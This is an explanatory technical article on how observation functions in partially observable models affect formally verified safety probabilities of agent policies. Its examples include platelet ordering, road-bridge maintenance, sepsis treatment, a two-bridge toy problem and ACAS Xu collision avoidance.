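# Partial observability and the observation function in verifying agent policies

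## What is an observation function, and what can a policy do with it?

An observation function takes the true state of the world and returns the information that reaches the agent, which may be the whole state, part of it, or a distorted version. The agent's policy, the rule it uses to pick actions, depends only on that information. If a robot's camera cannot see round a corner, its policy prescribes the same behaviour for the same picture, whether or not a person is standing behind the corner.

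Researchers who verify agents try to prove statements about them, for example that a policy fails with probability at most 2%. Such a proof depends on the policy, a mathematical model of the environment, and the observation function that connects the two. If any of these changes, the bound may no longer hold. The observation function is easy to overlook because in many models it passes the whole state to the agent.

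### States, observations and policies

A state is a list of features that describes everything the model represents about the world at one moment. S is the set of all states. *COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) verifies a policy that orders platelets for a blood bank, where stock expires within about five days. A state in that model lists the day of the week, the pending orders, and the number of units in stock at each remaining shelf life.

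The standard model of how states follow one another is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, and a transition function P, where P(s, a, s′) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. Most versions add a starting state and some reward or cost. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the world reached that state. At the blood bank, the action is the size of the order, and the randomness comes from the day's demand.

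An agent in an MDP may be very unsure what its actions will do, but it always knows which state it is in (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998, *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*). A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) drops this assumption by adding a set Z of observations and an observation function obs: S → Z. An observation, like a state, is a list of features, and the observed features may differ from the true ones. In Gross's study, obs is the identity, so the policy reads the exact stock.

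The simplest kind of policy is memoryless, which means that it uses only the current observation. In state s, an agent with memoryless policy π takes the action π(obs(s)). If obs(s) = obs(s′), then π(obs(s)) = π(obs(s′)), so the agent does the same thing in both states, even if they call for different actions. This situation is usually called aliasing. More training does not help, because the policy receives the same input in both states. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a robot in an office building that performs the same action in every corridor that looks the same, and they call this "hardly a promising approach". Choosing actions at random, with probabilities that depend on the observation, helps a little because the agent will sometimes do the right thing in each of the look-alike places. However, the probabilities must still be the same in all of those places. A policy with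 memory can do better, since earlier observations may distinguish the states.

### Classes of states that look alike

The observation function obs sorts the states into classes, one for each observation z, each containing all states s with obs(s) = z. A memoryless policy can only assign actions to classes, not to single states. *Verification and Control of Partially Observable Probabilistic Systems* (Norman, Parker and Zou) also requires that two states share an observation only if the same actions are available in both. Otherwise the agent could tell the states apart by their available actions.

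At one extreme, every class contains a single state, so different states always give different observations. *What should be observed for optimal reward in POMDPs?* (Konsta, Lluch Lafuente and Matheja, 2024) defines full observability this way. This is slightly wider than requiring obs to be the identity, because a sensor that reports a different code number for each state also qualifies, and a policy can be written in terms of the codes. At the other extreme, every state gives the same observation, so there is only one class. *Optimal Cost Almost-sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Chatterjee, Chmelík and colleagues, 2014) calls such models blind. Without randomness, a blind agent can only follow a list of actions fixed in advance.

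Most cases lie in between, and in these the number of classes poorly predicts what the agent can achieve. Konsta and colleagues use an agent on a line of five positions with a goal in the middle. The agent starts at random in one of the other four positions and can try to move left or right. Each attempt succeeds with a fixed probability, here 1/2, and otherwise the agent stays put. The agent always observes when it has reached the goal. If the four starting positions are grouped into k classes, the two actions give 2^k deterministic memoryless policies.

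| What the agent observes before arriving | Classes | Memoryless policies without randomness | Does one of them reach the goal from every start? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its exact position | 4 | 16 | Yes |
| Which side of the goal it is on | 2 | 4 | Yes |
| Its distance from the goal | 2 | 4 | No |
| Nothing | 1 | 2 | No |

Side and distance both give two classes, but they group the positions differently. An agent that knows its side can head for the goal from anywhere, while one that knows only its distance has to make the same move from the position just left of the goal as from the one just right of it. From one of those positions, the move leads away from the goal, so an agent that starts on that side never arrives. If the agent instead tosses a coin at every step, it reaches the goal after 10 steps on average. Konsta and colleagues treat the observation function as something a designer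 chooses by buying and placing sensors, and they ask which choice within a fixed budget keeps the expected cost below a given limit.

In other cases the sensors are given and the surroundings determine the classes. Norman and colleagues analyse a maze of eleven locations in which a robot, placed at random, senses only the walls around it. Three of the locations look the same to the robot because each has walls only to the east and west. If the robot knew it was in the middle one, its best move would be south. Because it doesn't know, its best move is north, where the next set of walls shows which of the three it was in. The robot's best policy, which uses past observations, takes 4.3 moves on average to reach the target, compared with 3.9 for a robot that can see its location.

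### Noisy sensors

In all these examples, a state produces one fixed observation, but real sensors also make mistakes. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Spaan, 2012) separates two sources of partial observability. Several states may give the same reading, or one state may give different readings on different occasions. For example, a face-recognition program may report person A when person B is in front of the camera.

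To describe a noisy sensor, the observation function has to return probabilities. Write O(s, z) for the probability of observing z in state s. For a world with two states and a sensor that is right 80% of the time, Spaan sets

O(s₁, z₁) = 0.8, O(s₁, z₂) = 0.2, O(s₂, z₁) = 0.2, O(s₂, z₂) = 0.8.

The same notation can describe a completely hidden state. If O(s₁, z₁) = O(s₂, z₁) = 1, the agent always receives z₁ and learns nothing from it. Kaelbling and colleagues also let the probability depend on the latest action, writing it O(s′, a, z′), where s′ is the state that the action led to. This is useful when the agent has to choose to look.

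Noisy observations seem to call for a richer theory, but Chatterjee and colleagues show that a deterministic observation function is enough. Their construction stores the last reading in the state. A new state is a pair (s, z), made up of the old state and the reading that the sensor has just given. The new transition probabilities are

P′((s, z), a, (s′, z′)) = P(s, a, s′) · O(s′, a, z′),

and the new observation function is obs′(s, z) = z. Read from left to right, the product means that the world first moves to s′ and the sensor then draws a reading z′ for it. Both random draws now belong to the transition. All that obs′ does is read off the second entry of the pair, and it does so without error.

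The construction turns the two states in the 80% sensor example into four. The class of z₁ contains (s₁, z₁), where the reading is right, and (s₂, z₁), where it is wrong. Sensor error is now a case of aliasing, because the agent cannot distinguish the state with the correct reading from the one with the false reading. The agent still receives the same readings with the same probabilities, so the construction preserves every property of the original states that one might want to verify. The model is larger, but Norman and colleagues note that it grows only polynomially. They also found in their case studies that the deterministic form was often enough.

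### Where the model comes from

Monahan (1982), in *A Survey of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, credits the first explicit POMDP model to Drake's 1962 MIT thesis, *Observation of a Markov process through a noisy channel*. Drake's adviser, Ronald Howard, had pictured a Markov decision process as a frog jumping between lily pads. Monahan's version adds fog over the pond, so the frog no longer knows which pad it is on.

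Control theorists, including Åström in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (1965), reached the same problem at about that time. In operations research, Smallwood and Sondik's *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* (1973) gave an algorithm for computing the best policy when a limited number of decisions remain. Their example was machine maintenance, where the controller sees outputs that are only probabilistically related to the machine's internal condition. Spaan explains that such problems are awkward because the machine has to be stopped for inspection, so getting information means losing operating time. Kaelbling and colleagues brought this work into artificial intelligence in 1998, thinking of robots that sometimes mistake a corridor for a corner.

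### Checking one policy and searching for a safe one

Fixing the policy π removes all choices from the model and leaves a purely probabilistic system, the induced Markov chain. In state s, the agent takes the action π(obs(s)), and the world moves to s′ with probability P(s, π(obs(s)), s′). The chain's states are the true states of the model, even though the policy depends only on observations, so we can ask how likely the agent is to meet a danger it cannot see.

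Probabilistic model checking answers such questions by computing the probability that a formally stated property holds in a probabilistic model. A model checker solves equations that account for every run of the model, instead of sampling some runs and counting the failures as a simulation would. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) describes the model checker Storm and begins with the simplest kind of property, reachability, meaning that the system eventually enters a given set of states. Gross used Storm to compute the probability that the blood bank runs out of platelets within 200 steps, written P=?(F≤200 empty), where F stands for "finally". For the trained policy, the probability was 2.9%.

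That figure applies to one policy. Whether another policy would do better, or whether any policy meets a given safety limit, is a separate question. Volk and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model of a children's game in which the players must pick all the fruit before a raven reaches the orchard. Storm computes the policy with the best chance of winning. Under that policy, the players have a 0.77 probability of picking all the cherries before the raven arrives. Under the best policy for picking cherries, the probability is 0.91. The first policy would therefore fail a safety requirement of 0.9, although another policy satisfies it.

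When one checks a given policy, the observation function obs determines which action the agent takes in each state. When one searches for a safe policy, obs limits the candidates, because the agent cannot carry out a policy that treats two look-alike states differently after the same history of observations and actions. For example, in a variant of the orchard game, somebody secretly removes some of the fruit before play begins. The best chance of winning is 0.6657 for players who can see how much fruit is left, and 0.6599 for players who know only which kinds they can still pick. Partial observability also makes the search much harder. In an MDP, some memoryless deterministic policy is always optimal for reachability, and efficient methods can find it. Norman and colleagues note that this no longer holds for POMDPs, and that computing the best achievable probability is undecidable in general.

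### Two bridges

The rest of the discussion uses the following example. An agent stands at a river with a left bridge and a right bridge. Exactly one is broken, with probability 1/2 for each, and it stays broken. The agent can cross left, cross right, or inspect. An inspection correctly identifies the broken bridge with probability 0.9 and otherwise identifies the sound bridge as broken. Errors are independent across inspections. Crossing the broken bridge counts as failure. The agent must eventually cross, because otherwise inspecting forever would count as safe.

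The river example is closely related to the tiger problem, which Kaelbling and colleagues made well known. In the tiger problem, an agent faces two doors, one with a tiger behind it, and can listen before opening one. Listening gives the right answer 85% of the time. The agent collects rewards and penalties, and the tiger moves at random after every opening. The river example has a single crossing, and only the probability of failure matters.

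A state of the two-bridge model has three features:

- broken: left or right
- place: at the start, safely across, or fallen
- report: the result of the last inspection, which is left, right, or none

Because the report is part of the state, the observation function can be deterministic. From the state (left, start, none), an inspection leads to (left, start, left) with probability 0.9 and to (left, start, right) with probability 0.1. For the agent described above, obs drops the first feature and keeps the other two: obs(broken, place, report) = (place, report). The six states in which the agent has not yet crossed fall into three classes of two states each.

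If the agent instead sees the whole state, it can cross right when the left bridge is broken and left when the right bridge is broken, without inspecting first. The probability of reaching a state with place = fallen is then 0. An agent that receives only (place, report) cannot follow this policy, because the policy requires different actions in (left, start, none) and (right, start, none), and both states give the observation (start, none).

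## How does a verified probability depend on the observation function?

Checking a finished memoryless policy against a model is a mechanical procedure that uses the observation function in only one step. Changing the observation function can leave the verified probability the same, double it, or make a policy that never failed fail every time.

### Building the chain

In 2022 Gross, with Jansen, Junges and Pérez, released COOL-MC, a tool that connects the model checker Storm to policies from reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error with rewards. Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, writes out the tool's procedure with the observation function included:

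1. Start at the initial state.
2. In the current state s, compute obs(s).
3. Query the policy for its action, a = π(obs(s)).
4. Add every state s′ with P(s, a, s′) > 0 to the chain, together with that probability.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each new state until no new states appear.
6. Pass the finished chain and the property to the model checker.

The result is the induced Markov chain. Its transition probabilities are

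Tr(s, s′) = P(s, π(obs(s)), s′).

The policy only has to answer queries, so it can be a lookup table, a neural network of any size or, in principle, a language model.

To find the probability of failure, write x(s) for the probability of eventually failing from state s. If s is a failure state, x(s) = 1. If no failure state is reachable from s, x(s) = 0. In all other states,

x(s) = Σ Tr(s, s′) · x(s′),

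where the sum runs over all states s′. The model checker solves these equations together and reports x for the initial state. The observation function affects the answer only through Tr.

If another function obs′ replaces obs and everything else stays the same, the agent takes the action π(obs′(s)) in state s, which may differ from π(obs(s)). A different action can lead to different successors, so states may enter or leave the chain and the coefficients of the equations may change. If the two actions agree in every state of the original chain, the construction returns the same chain, and the verified probability holds for obs′ without a new check.

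In another 2026 study, Gross used COOL-MC on a policy that schedules repairs for three road bridges over 20 years. The policy receives the condition of each bridge on a scale from 0 to 9, the money left in the current four-year budget, the position in that budget cycle, and the year. In one test, the policy always received "first year" as its position in the cycle, while the actual position in the model still advanced normally. The chain shrank from 27,033 states to 18,218, and the probability of ever using up the budget fell to about an eighth of its former value.

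The same study also changes each of the other things a verified probability depends on. The table starts from the probability that the trained policy ever uses up its budget and changes one thing at a time.

| What changes | How | Chances in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 1.17 |
| Policy | It orders a major repair wherever it used to order a minor one | 22.0 |
| Model | The budget is 9 units instead of 10 | 2.02 |
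| Observation function | The policy always receives "third year" as its position in the cycle | 4.89 |
| Property | Some bridge fails, instead of the budget running out | 35,500 |

Gross made up the model's transition probabilities for the demonstration, so the resulting probabilities mean little for real bridges. The comparison still shows that a figure such as "1.17 in a million" holds only for one combination of policy, model, observation function and property.

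### The two bridges without inspection

The river example is small enough to solve by hand. Suppose the agent cannot inspect, so it must immediately cross left or right. The procedure needs a single initial state, but the example starts in (left, start, none) or (right, start, none) with probability 1/2 each. The usual solution is to add an initial state whose only step chooses between these two at random. Gross does the same in the sepsis study, where the first step draws a patient's condition from the hospital's admission figures.

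Under the policy that always crosses left, the agent falls if the left bridge is broken, so x(left, start, none) = 1. It arrives safely if the right bridge is broken, so x(right, start, none) = 0. From the extra initial state, the probability of failure is 1/2 · 1 + 1/2 · 0 = 1/2.

A policy that tosses a coin needs a slightly different chain, because a state no longer has a single action. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, weight each action by the probability that the policy gives it. With the observation function written in, their formula becomes

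Tr(s, s′) = Σ π(a | obs(s)) · P(s, a, s′),

where the sum runs over the actions a. If an action leads to s′ with probability 0.2 and the policy takes it with probability 0.3, it contributes 0.06. For the coin toss, the formula gives a failure probability of 1/2 from (left, start, none) and 1/2 from (right, start, none), so the overall figure is again 1/2.

More generally, suppose the agent crosses left with probability q. It fails with probability q if the left bridge is broken and 1 − q if the right one is. The average is 1/2 for every q, but the failure probability from the worse start is max(q, 1 − q), which is smallest at q = 1/2. A coin toss is therefore better than a fixed choice if the property concerns the worst start, but no different if it concerns the average. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) defines a policy as safe when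 its failure probability stays below a threshold from every possible start. With a threshold of 0.6, the coin toss would meet this definition and the fixed choice would not.

The coin also shows why the chain must contain the policy's real randomness. An earlier shortcut in COOL-MC treated a random policy as if it always took its most likely action. At the river, it would treat a policy that crosses left 51% of the time as one that always crosses left. Gross and Spieker compared the shortcut with their own method on a game in which a player climbs a wall while objects fall. The shortcut gave a collision probability of 0, but the correct value was 1. In two other games the main figures agreed, but the shortcut is hard to trust because nothing in its output shows when it is wrong.

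So far the policy's observations have included nothing useful about the bridges. We now restore the missing feature, and the policy crosses whichever bridge the reading does not show as broken. The next table gives its failure probability under three observation functions.

| Reading for the broken bridge | Left is broken | Right is broken | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true one | 0 | 0 | 0 |
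| Always "left" | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Left and right swapped | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The policy and the river are the same in all three rows. The swapped reading contains just as much information as the true one, and a policy designed for it would never fail.

### A blood bank with one reading missing

In the stockout check of Gross's platelet study, the trained policy, which reads the exact stock, can reach only 5,209 of the full model's 1,684,220 states. The reduction is smaller in the sepsis model, where all 717 states stay reachable but the number of transitions falls from 112,821 to 35,045.

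The 2.9% risk of running out covers 200 steps, or about 100 days, because the model uses one step for each day's order and another for that day's demand. The best possible policy for the same model has a risk of about 3 in 10 billion. Almost all of the 2.9% therefore comes from imperfect training, and the agent already has all the information it needs.

Gross removed the trained policy's inputs one at a time and verified the policy again each time to find out which inputs it relies on. This technique, called feature pruning, comes from *Safety-Oriented Pruning and Interpretation of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024). The policy is a neural network, and each neuron in its first layer computes a weighted sum of the inputs. Pruning a feature sets all of its weights to zero, so each sum is the same as if the feature itself were zero. The pruned policy with the old observation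 function therefore behaves exactly like the old policy with a new observation function that reports zero for that feature in every state.

For the blood bank, the most important inputs were the counts of the freshest platelets. When the policy received a count of zero for units with five days left, the risk of a stockout rose by 1,048%, from 2.9% to about 33%. When it received zero for units with four days left, the risk rose by 883%, to nearly 29%. Removing the day of the week or either of the two oldest age groups lowered the risk, by up to 30%. Removing the pending orders had no effect.

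The ranking depends on the property. The probability that the store fills up completely was originally 1.05%. The oldest platelets mattered most for this property, and removing them from the observation raised the probability by 37%. Removing the freshest ones lowered it by 3%.

Zero is also a meaningful value in this model. The count of five-day platelets is the number that arrived that morning from the previous day's order, so a zero means that nothing arrived. A human manager who saw that count would probably order more. The trained policy instead ran out far more often, which suggests that it combines the age groups in some way that a false zero disrupts. The 33% risk applies to this particular false reading, and a different constant could give a different figure.

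### Reliance on a feature and the worth of the information

Gross and Spieker describe pruning a taxi's passenger input as removing its "passenger sensor". If the probability of running out of fuel stays the same, they conclude that the feature does not influence this kind of safety. That is correct for the policy they tested, but it does not show that a designer could leave out the sensor and train an equally good policy. Similarly, a sensor was not necessarily worth buying just because removing it does great damage.

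The blood bank results show that pruning cannot measure what information is worth, because removing some inputs made stockouts rarer. Extra information never hurts an agent with the best possible policy, since the policy can always ignore it. The improvement from removing an input can therefore only reflect how this particular network uses that input.

The two measures can also differ in the other direction. If the policy that always crosses left at the river is given the true state, pruning the feature that identifies the broken bridge changes nothing, because the policy never uses it. But a better policy could use that feature to reduce the risk of failure from 1/2 to 0. Conversely, an agent might have two gauges that always show the same number. If its policy reads only the first, pruning that gauge could be disastrous, even though a policy could read the second instead.

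Measuring the value of information requires comparing the best policy for one observation function with the best policy for another. Konsta and colleagues do this on a three-by-three grid. The goal is in the bottom right corner, and the agent starts at random on one of the other squares. If it sees its exact position, it needs 2.25 steps on average. It can match that with only two sensors, on the two squares above the goal, by going right until a sensor responds and then going down. If the sensors are instead on the middle and right squares of the top row, the best average is 2.75 steps. Most of the information in the exact position therefore has no value for this task, although a policy trained on exact positions might perform badly if it lost any of them.

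This comparison takes much more computation than pruning, since every observation function requires a new search for a policy. For memoryless policies, the method in *Scaling Observation-aware Planning in Uncertain Domains* (Zvizdenco, Veiga Bosquetti and colleagues, 2026) handles problems about a thousand times larger than the earlier method could and cuts running times by five orders of magnitude. For policies in general, finding an observation function that meets a cost limit is undecidable.

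There is a third option between pruning and retraining. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) proposes to keep the original policy and average its action probabilities over the values that the missing feature could have, given the features still known. The paper prefers this to training new policies on fewer features, which may fail to converge under partial observability, and to filling in an arbitrary value. The river shows how the three options differ. Start from the policy that reads the true state and never fails, and take away the feature that names the broken bridge:

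- Filling in a constant gives a fixed choice, which fails with certainty from one of the two starts.
- Averaging gives the coin toss, because the policy would cross left in half of the cases and right in the other half.
- Retraining could give any mixture of left and right, since all of them fail with probability 1/2 overall.

Keeping the policy fixed is the right way to explain what a given policy does, and it can reveal a weakness that the verified probability does not show. The sepsis policy chooses doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure. Storm represents each patient condition as a number, and obs turns that number into 47 clinical measurements for the policy. In the model, patients survive with probability 0.8751, the highest that any policy can reach. However, pruning showed that the policy relies mainly on one of the 47 inputs, the amount of fluid given in the previous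 four hours. Gross suspects that it has learned to continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient's organs. This does not lower the survival probability in the model, but it could matter for patients whose earlier doses have a different relation to their condition.

### Remapping and lumping a fuel gauge

Pruning replaces a reading with zero, but designers more often want to know the effect of a coarser instrument. Gross, Jansen, Junges and Pérez added two transformations to COOL-MC for this purpose and tested them on a simulated taxi. The taxi has to complete two jobs without running out of fuel, and its tank holds 10 units.

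Remapping changes each reading before it reaches the policy. Write a state as (q, i), where i is the fuel level and q stands for everything else, and let μ be the function that changes the reading. The new policy is

τ(q, i) = π(q, μ(i)).

In one example, μ turns every fuel level from 6 to 10 into 6, so the taxi cannot tell a full tank from one that is a little over half full. Each state still has exactly one action, so the construction gives a Markov chain and a single probability.

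Lumping also groups levels, but in each state it allows every action that the policy would take at any level in the group, instead of using one level to represent them all. Suppose that levels 8, 9 and 10 form a group, and that in a certain place the policy drives east at level 8 and north at levels 9 and 10. Remapping the group to 8 makes the taxi drive east at all three levels, while lumping allows either direction at each. The result is an MDP because these choices remain open, and Storm computes the highest and lowest probability over all ways of making them.

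These bounds apply to any gauge that reports a level from the correct group, even if it reports a different one each time. The probabilities for the original policy and the remapping to 8 both lie between them. The bounds may be wider than necessary, because the choices that produce the extreme values can depend on the exact fuel level, which a gauge that lumps levels together would not show. In the taxi tests, the bounds moved closer together as the groups became smaller.

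The road-bridge study contains two more remappings, with very different results. In the first, Gross reduced the condition of bridge 1 from ten levels to three by replacing ratings of 0–3 with 2, 4–6 with 5, and 7–9 with 7. (The study calls this "feature lumping", but it uses one representative per group, so it is a remapping in the sense above.) The probability that some bridge fails went from 3.547% to 3.542%. Gross concludes that a rough rating of bridge 1 is enough for this policy. That holds as long as the rating falls in the correct group, which it would not if an inspector rated a 7 as a 5.

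In the second remapping, the policy always received a year between 16 and 19, as if the 20-year period were nearly over. The probability of a bridge failure rose from 3.55% to 7.54%. Nothing after year 20 affects the training rewards, and Gross concludes that the policy had learned to save on repairs towards the end of the period. The original check could not separate this habit from the rest of the policy's behaviour, because the policy received late years only when the end really was near.

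### When a study leaves the observation function out

Many verification studies leave out the observation function, some of them explicitly. Bacci and Parker write that they "ignore issues of partial observability" because they are verifying a given policy, not learning one. This is mathematically sound for a memoryless policy. If π maps observations to actions, then π′(s) = π(obs(s)) maps states to actions and produces the same Markov chain, so a verifier can treat the sensors as part of the policy. For the same reason, COOL-MC could verify policies under altered observations in 2022, although its developers left partially observable models for later work. The same approach doesn't work for policies with memory, because their actions can depend on earlier observations as well as the current state.

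The drawback is that the stated result no longer mentions the sensors. A new camera changes π′ even if the trained network stays the same, and the old proof does not cover the new policy. Bacci and Parker also leave out randomness in what the agent perceives. Their bounds assume that the same state always leads to the same action probabilities. A noisy sensor can still meet this assumption if its errors depend only on the current state. In that case, one can average the policy's action probabilities over the possible readings and verify the averaged policy.

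In the road-bridge study, Gross assumes full observability for lack of data. Trained inspectors can differ by several points when they rate the same component, and routine inspections often miss internal corrosion. A partially observable model would need the frequency of each error, which is rarely available for real bridge networks. The study therefore treats the ratings as correct, so its 3.5% figure applies to a policy that receives the true condition of every bridge.

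## Is the verified property about the world or about the agent's inputs?

The probabilities so far all concern true states of a model, such as an empty platelet store or a failed bridge. Much of the research on neural-network policies instead proves claims about only the network's inputs and outputs. Such a proof can be correct even when the agent causes the accident that the proof seems to rule out.

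### One decision or a whole run

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) sorts verification methods partly by whether the guarantee is certain or probabilistic, and partly by how much time it covers. Step-wise methods examine a single decision. They take a network f, a set X of inputs and a set Y of forbidden outputs, and check whether any x in X gives an f(x) in Y. If none does, the network has the input-output property defined by X and Y. Some solvers search directly for an input that violates this property. Others compute an outer bound on the network's possible outputs for inputs in X. The property holds if this bound does not overlap Y. Otherwise, the solver usually has to split X into smaller pieces and try again.

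Multi-step methods include the environment in the analysis and check whether any run can reach an unsafe state. This is a closed-loop property, because the policy's actions change the world and the changed world determines the policy's next inputs.

The survey's example is a robot that steers by lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. From the lidar readings and the direction of the goal, the network computes scores y₀, y₁ and y₂ for going forward, left and right, and the robot takes the action with the highest score. Let X contain one input that shows an obstacle straight ahead, plus all inputs that differ from it by at most a small amount in each number. The input-output property is

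max(y₁, y₂) > y₀ for every input in X.

The closed-loop property for the same robot is

sₜ ∉ S_unsafe for every starting state s₀ in X₀ and every time t ≥ 0,

where S_unsafe is the set of collision states. X is a set of inputs, while X₀ and S_unsafe are sets of true states.

The margin around the example input allows for small measurement errors, but not for a lidar that misses the obstacle altogether, as it might miss a glass door.

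| | The input shows an obstacle | The input shows no obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| There is an obstacle ahead | The robot turns | The robot may drive into the obstacle |
| There is no obstacle ahead | The robot turns unnecessarily | The robot may go forward, which is harmless |

The proof covers only observations in X, the set of inputs for which the network was verified. It supports a claim about obstacles only if the observation obs(s) is in X for every state s with an obstacle ahead. This depends on the sensor and the surroundings, so no analysis of the network can establish it. If the lidar misses an obstacle with probability m, the robot may drive toward an obstacle with probability up to m, even if the network behaves correctly on all of X.

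A robot that detects every obstacle can still crash by turning too late or turning into a wall. Marzari and colleagues also point out that small errors can accumulate over a run, even if each decision is robust on its own.

The river example also has this gap, and there we can put a number on it. Suppose the agent inspects once and then crosses the bridge not reported as broken. We can prove that this policy never crosses a bridge reported as broken by checking only the observations (start, left) and (start, right), but the agent still falls with probability 0.1.

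### Aircraft that turn as specified and still collide

The best-studied example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers computed the best advisories in advance and stored them in a table of more than 2 GB, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. Researchers therefore trained 45 small networks to replace the table, one for each combination of the previous advisory and the time until the two aircraft reach the same altitude. Together the networks take up less than 3 MB. Each network's inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, its direction and heading, and both speeds. The network scores five advisories, and the system issues the one with the lowest score: clear of conflict, a weak left or right turn (1.5° per second), or a strong left or right turn (3° per second).

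*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents a solver that checks input-output properties of these networks. Each network has 300 units that compute max(0, x), which is linear on either side of zero. Once we know which side every unit is on, the standard simplex method can solve the resulting linear problem, but there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations of sides, too many to check one by one. The solver therefore lets units temporarily violate the max rule, repairs the violations one at a time, and splits a unit into its two cases only if repeated repairs fail. It searches for an input that breaks the property, and if it rules out every such input, the property is proved, apart from possible rounding errors.

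| Property | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is far away and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500 | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 |
| In the same situation, "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | 36 | Proved for 1, violated by 35 |
| If the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all |
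| If it is straight ahead and moving away more slowly, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all |
| With large vertical separation, the advisory is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer |
| With large vertical separation and a previous "weak left", the advisory is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated |
| Four further properties, each for one network | 4 | Proved |

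The researchers accepted the 35 violations because the networks are designed to favour repeating the previous advisory. In the violation after "weak left", the network's output differed from the original table, and the researchers planned to fix this by retraining.

The property about an approaching aircraft covers distances from 1,500 to 1,800 feet, with one aircraft flying at 980 feet per second or more and the other at 960 or more. The gap closes at over 1,900 feet per second, so they meet in less than a second. In that time, even a strong turn moves an aircraft less than 30 feet sideways. If they are at the same altitude, then whatever the network advises, they will pass well within 500 feet of each other, which counts as a near mid-air collision. The proof is a useful check on the network, but it does not guarantee safety, because it cannot show whether earlier advisories would have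 kept the aircraft apart. Katz and colleagues left that question to future work.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, address this question under favourable assumptions: the sensors are perfect, the protected aircraft follows every advisory immediately, and the other aircraft flies straight at constant speed. A run starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart and fails if they come within 500 feet at the same altitude. The analysis checks for failure once per second, whenever the system issues an advisory.

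Bak and Tran changed the observation function to make the analysis manageable. They divided positions, speeds and headings into cells and rounded each state to a representative of its cell before the network received it, much like the remapping of the taxi's fuel gauge. All states in a cell then lead to the same advisory, so it is enough to run the network once per cell, without analyzing its internal structure.

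Bak and Tran worked backwards from the collisions. They divided the unsafe states into 1,267,200 pieces, using cells of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5°. For each piece, they computed exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, and kept the cells in which the network would have given the advisory that leads to the collision. They repeated this until no earlier states remained, which proves the piece unreachable, or until they reached a permitted starting state.

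Within a minute, the search found collisions in the rounded system. Bak and Tran then replayed the same starting states with the original networks and no rounding, and the aircraft still collided. In one case, the protected aircraft was already moving out of the other's path when the system turned it back. In another, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the angle to the other aircraft jumped from −π to π. Both values describe the same direction, so the observation changed abruptly although the physical situation did not. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause of the collision.

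The rounded system has been proved safe in a restricted case, with finer cells and the protected aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 3.7 million cases and about 32 minutes. At 964.1 feet per second, which is below that range, the aircraft can collide under the original system.

Replaying a collision from the rounded system on the original system tests whether it also happens there, but a safety proof for the rounded system does not carry over to the original. Rounding changes the input and can therefore change the advisory, so the proof covers only an aircraft that has the rounding step installed. Bak and Tran suggest that installing it could be worthwhile because it would make certification easier, though it would slightly reduce performance.

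Simulation would probably have missed the most surprising failures. Bak and Tran ran 150 million random encounters in which the aircraft started at different altitudes. These averaged 0.07 collisions per 1.5 million encounters, and the protected aircraft never flew faster than 343 feet per second in any of the collisions. Earlier simulations with sensor noise had put the probability of a near collision at about 1 in 10,000, but could not separate the effects of noise from faults in the policy. The perfect-sensor analysis shows that the policy can be at fault.

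Most tools still focus on single decisions. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the Reluplex approach to convolutional networks, which are often used for images. Other recent methods try to find all the inputs in X that lead to forbidden outputs. On a benchmark for vertical collision avoidance, Marzari and colleagues report that an exact method took 6,352 seconds, while an approximate one found about 90% of the set in 0.3 seconds. Finding these inputs helps with retraining, but it does not show which of them can occur in a real run. The survey compares tools on ACAS Xu and other control tasks without the closed loop, because multi-step verification has no standard benchmarks yet. It also lists policies with memory as an open problem.

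### Formulas about states and formulas about observations

A closed-loop formula describes situations using labels such as "empty" or "fallen", which a labelling function L attaches to each state. The model therefore has two functions on states. The function obs determines what the policy receives, and L provides the labels used in the formula. If the labels depend on hidden features, the formula can describe dangers that the agent cannot detect, whereas labels that depend only on observations limit it to how things appear to the agent.

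In the river example, the same Markov chain correctly gives a probability of 0 that the agent crosses a bridge reported as broken and a probability of 0.1 that it falls. Calling either event "unsafe crossing" in a report without defining the term would mislead readers.

The logic that Norman and colleagues developed for POMDPs uses observations as its basic statements. A condition α has the form

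α ::= true | o | ¬α | α ∧ α,

where o is an observation. From such conditions one can build formulas such as P≥0.9[F α], which requires α to become true eventually with probability at least 0.9, and formulas with a time limit. If two states give the same observation, they satisfy the same conditions, so a formula cannot directly name a failure that the agent does not notice.

In the maze, the target is the dead end of one of three corridors, and a robot that observed only the walls could not tell it from the other two dead ends. Norman and colleagues therefore gave the target its own observation so that the formula could refer to it. As a result, the robot in the model always detects when it has reached the target. The model would be wrong for a robot that could pass through its target without detecting it.

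Rewards are less restricted, because in this logic they can depend on the true state. For example, an agent might fail permanently without noticing. If every failed state has reward 1 and all others have reward 0, the expected reward at step k is the probability that the agent has failed by step k. The logic can bound this probability.

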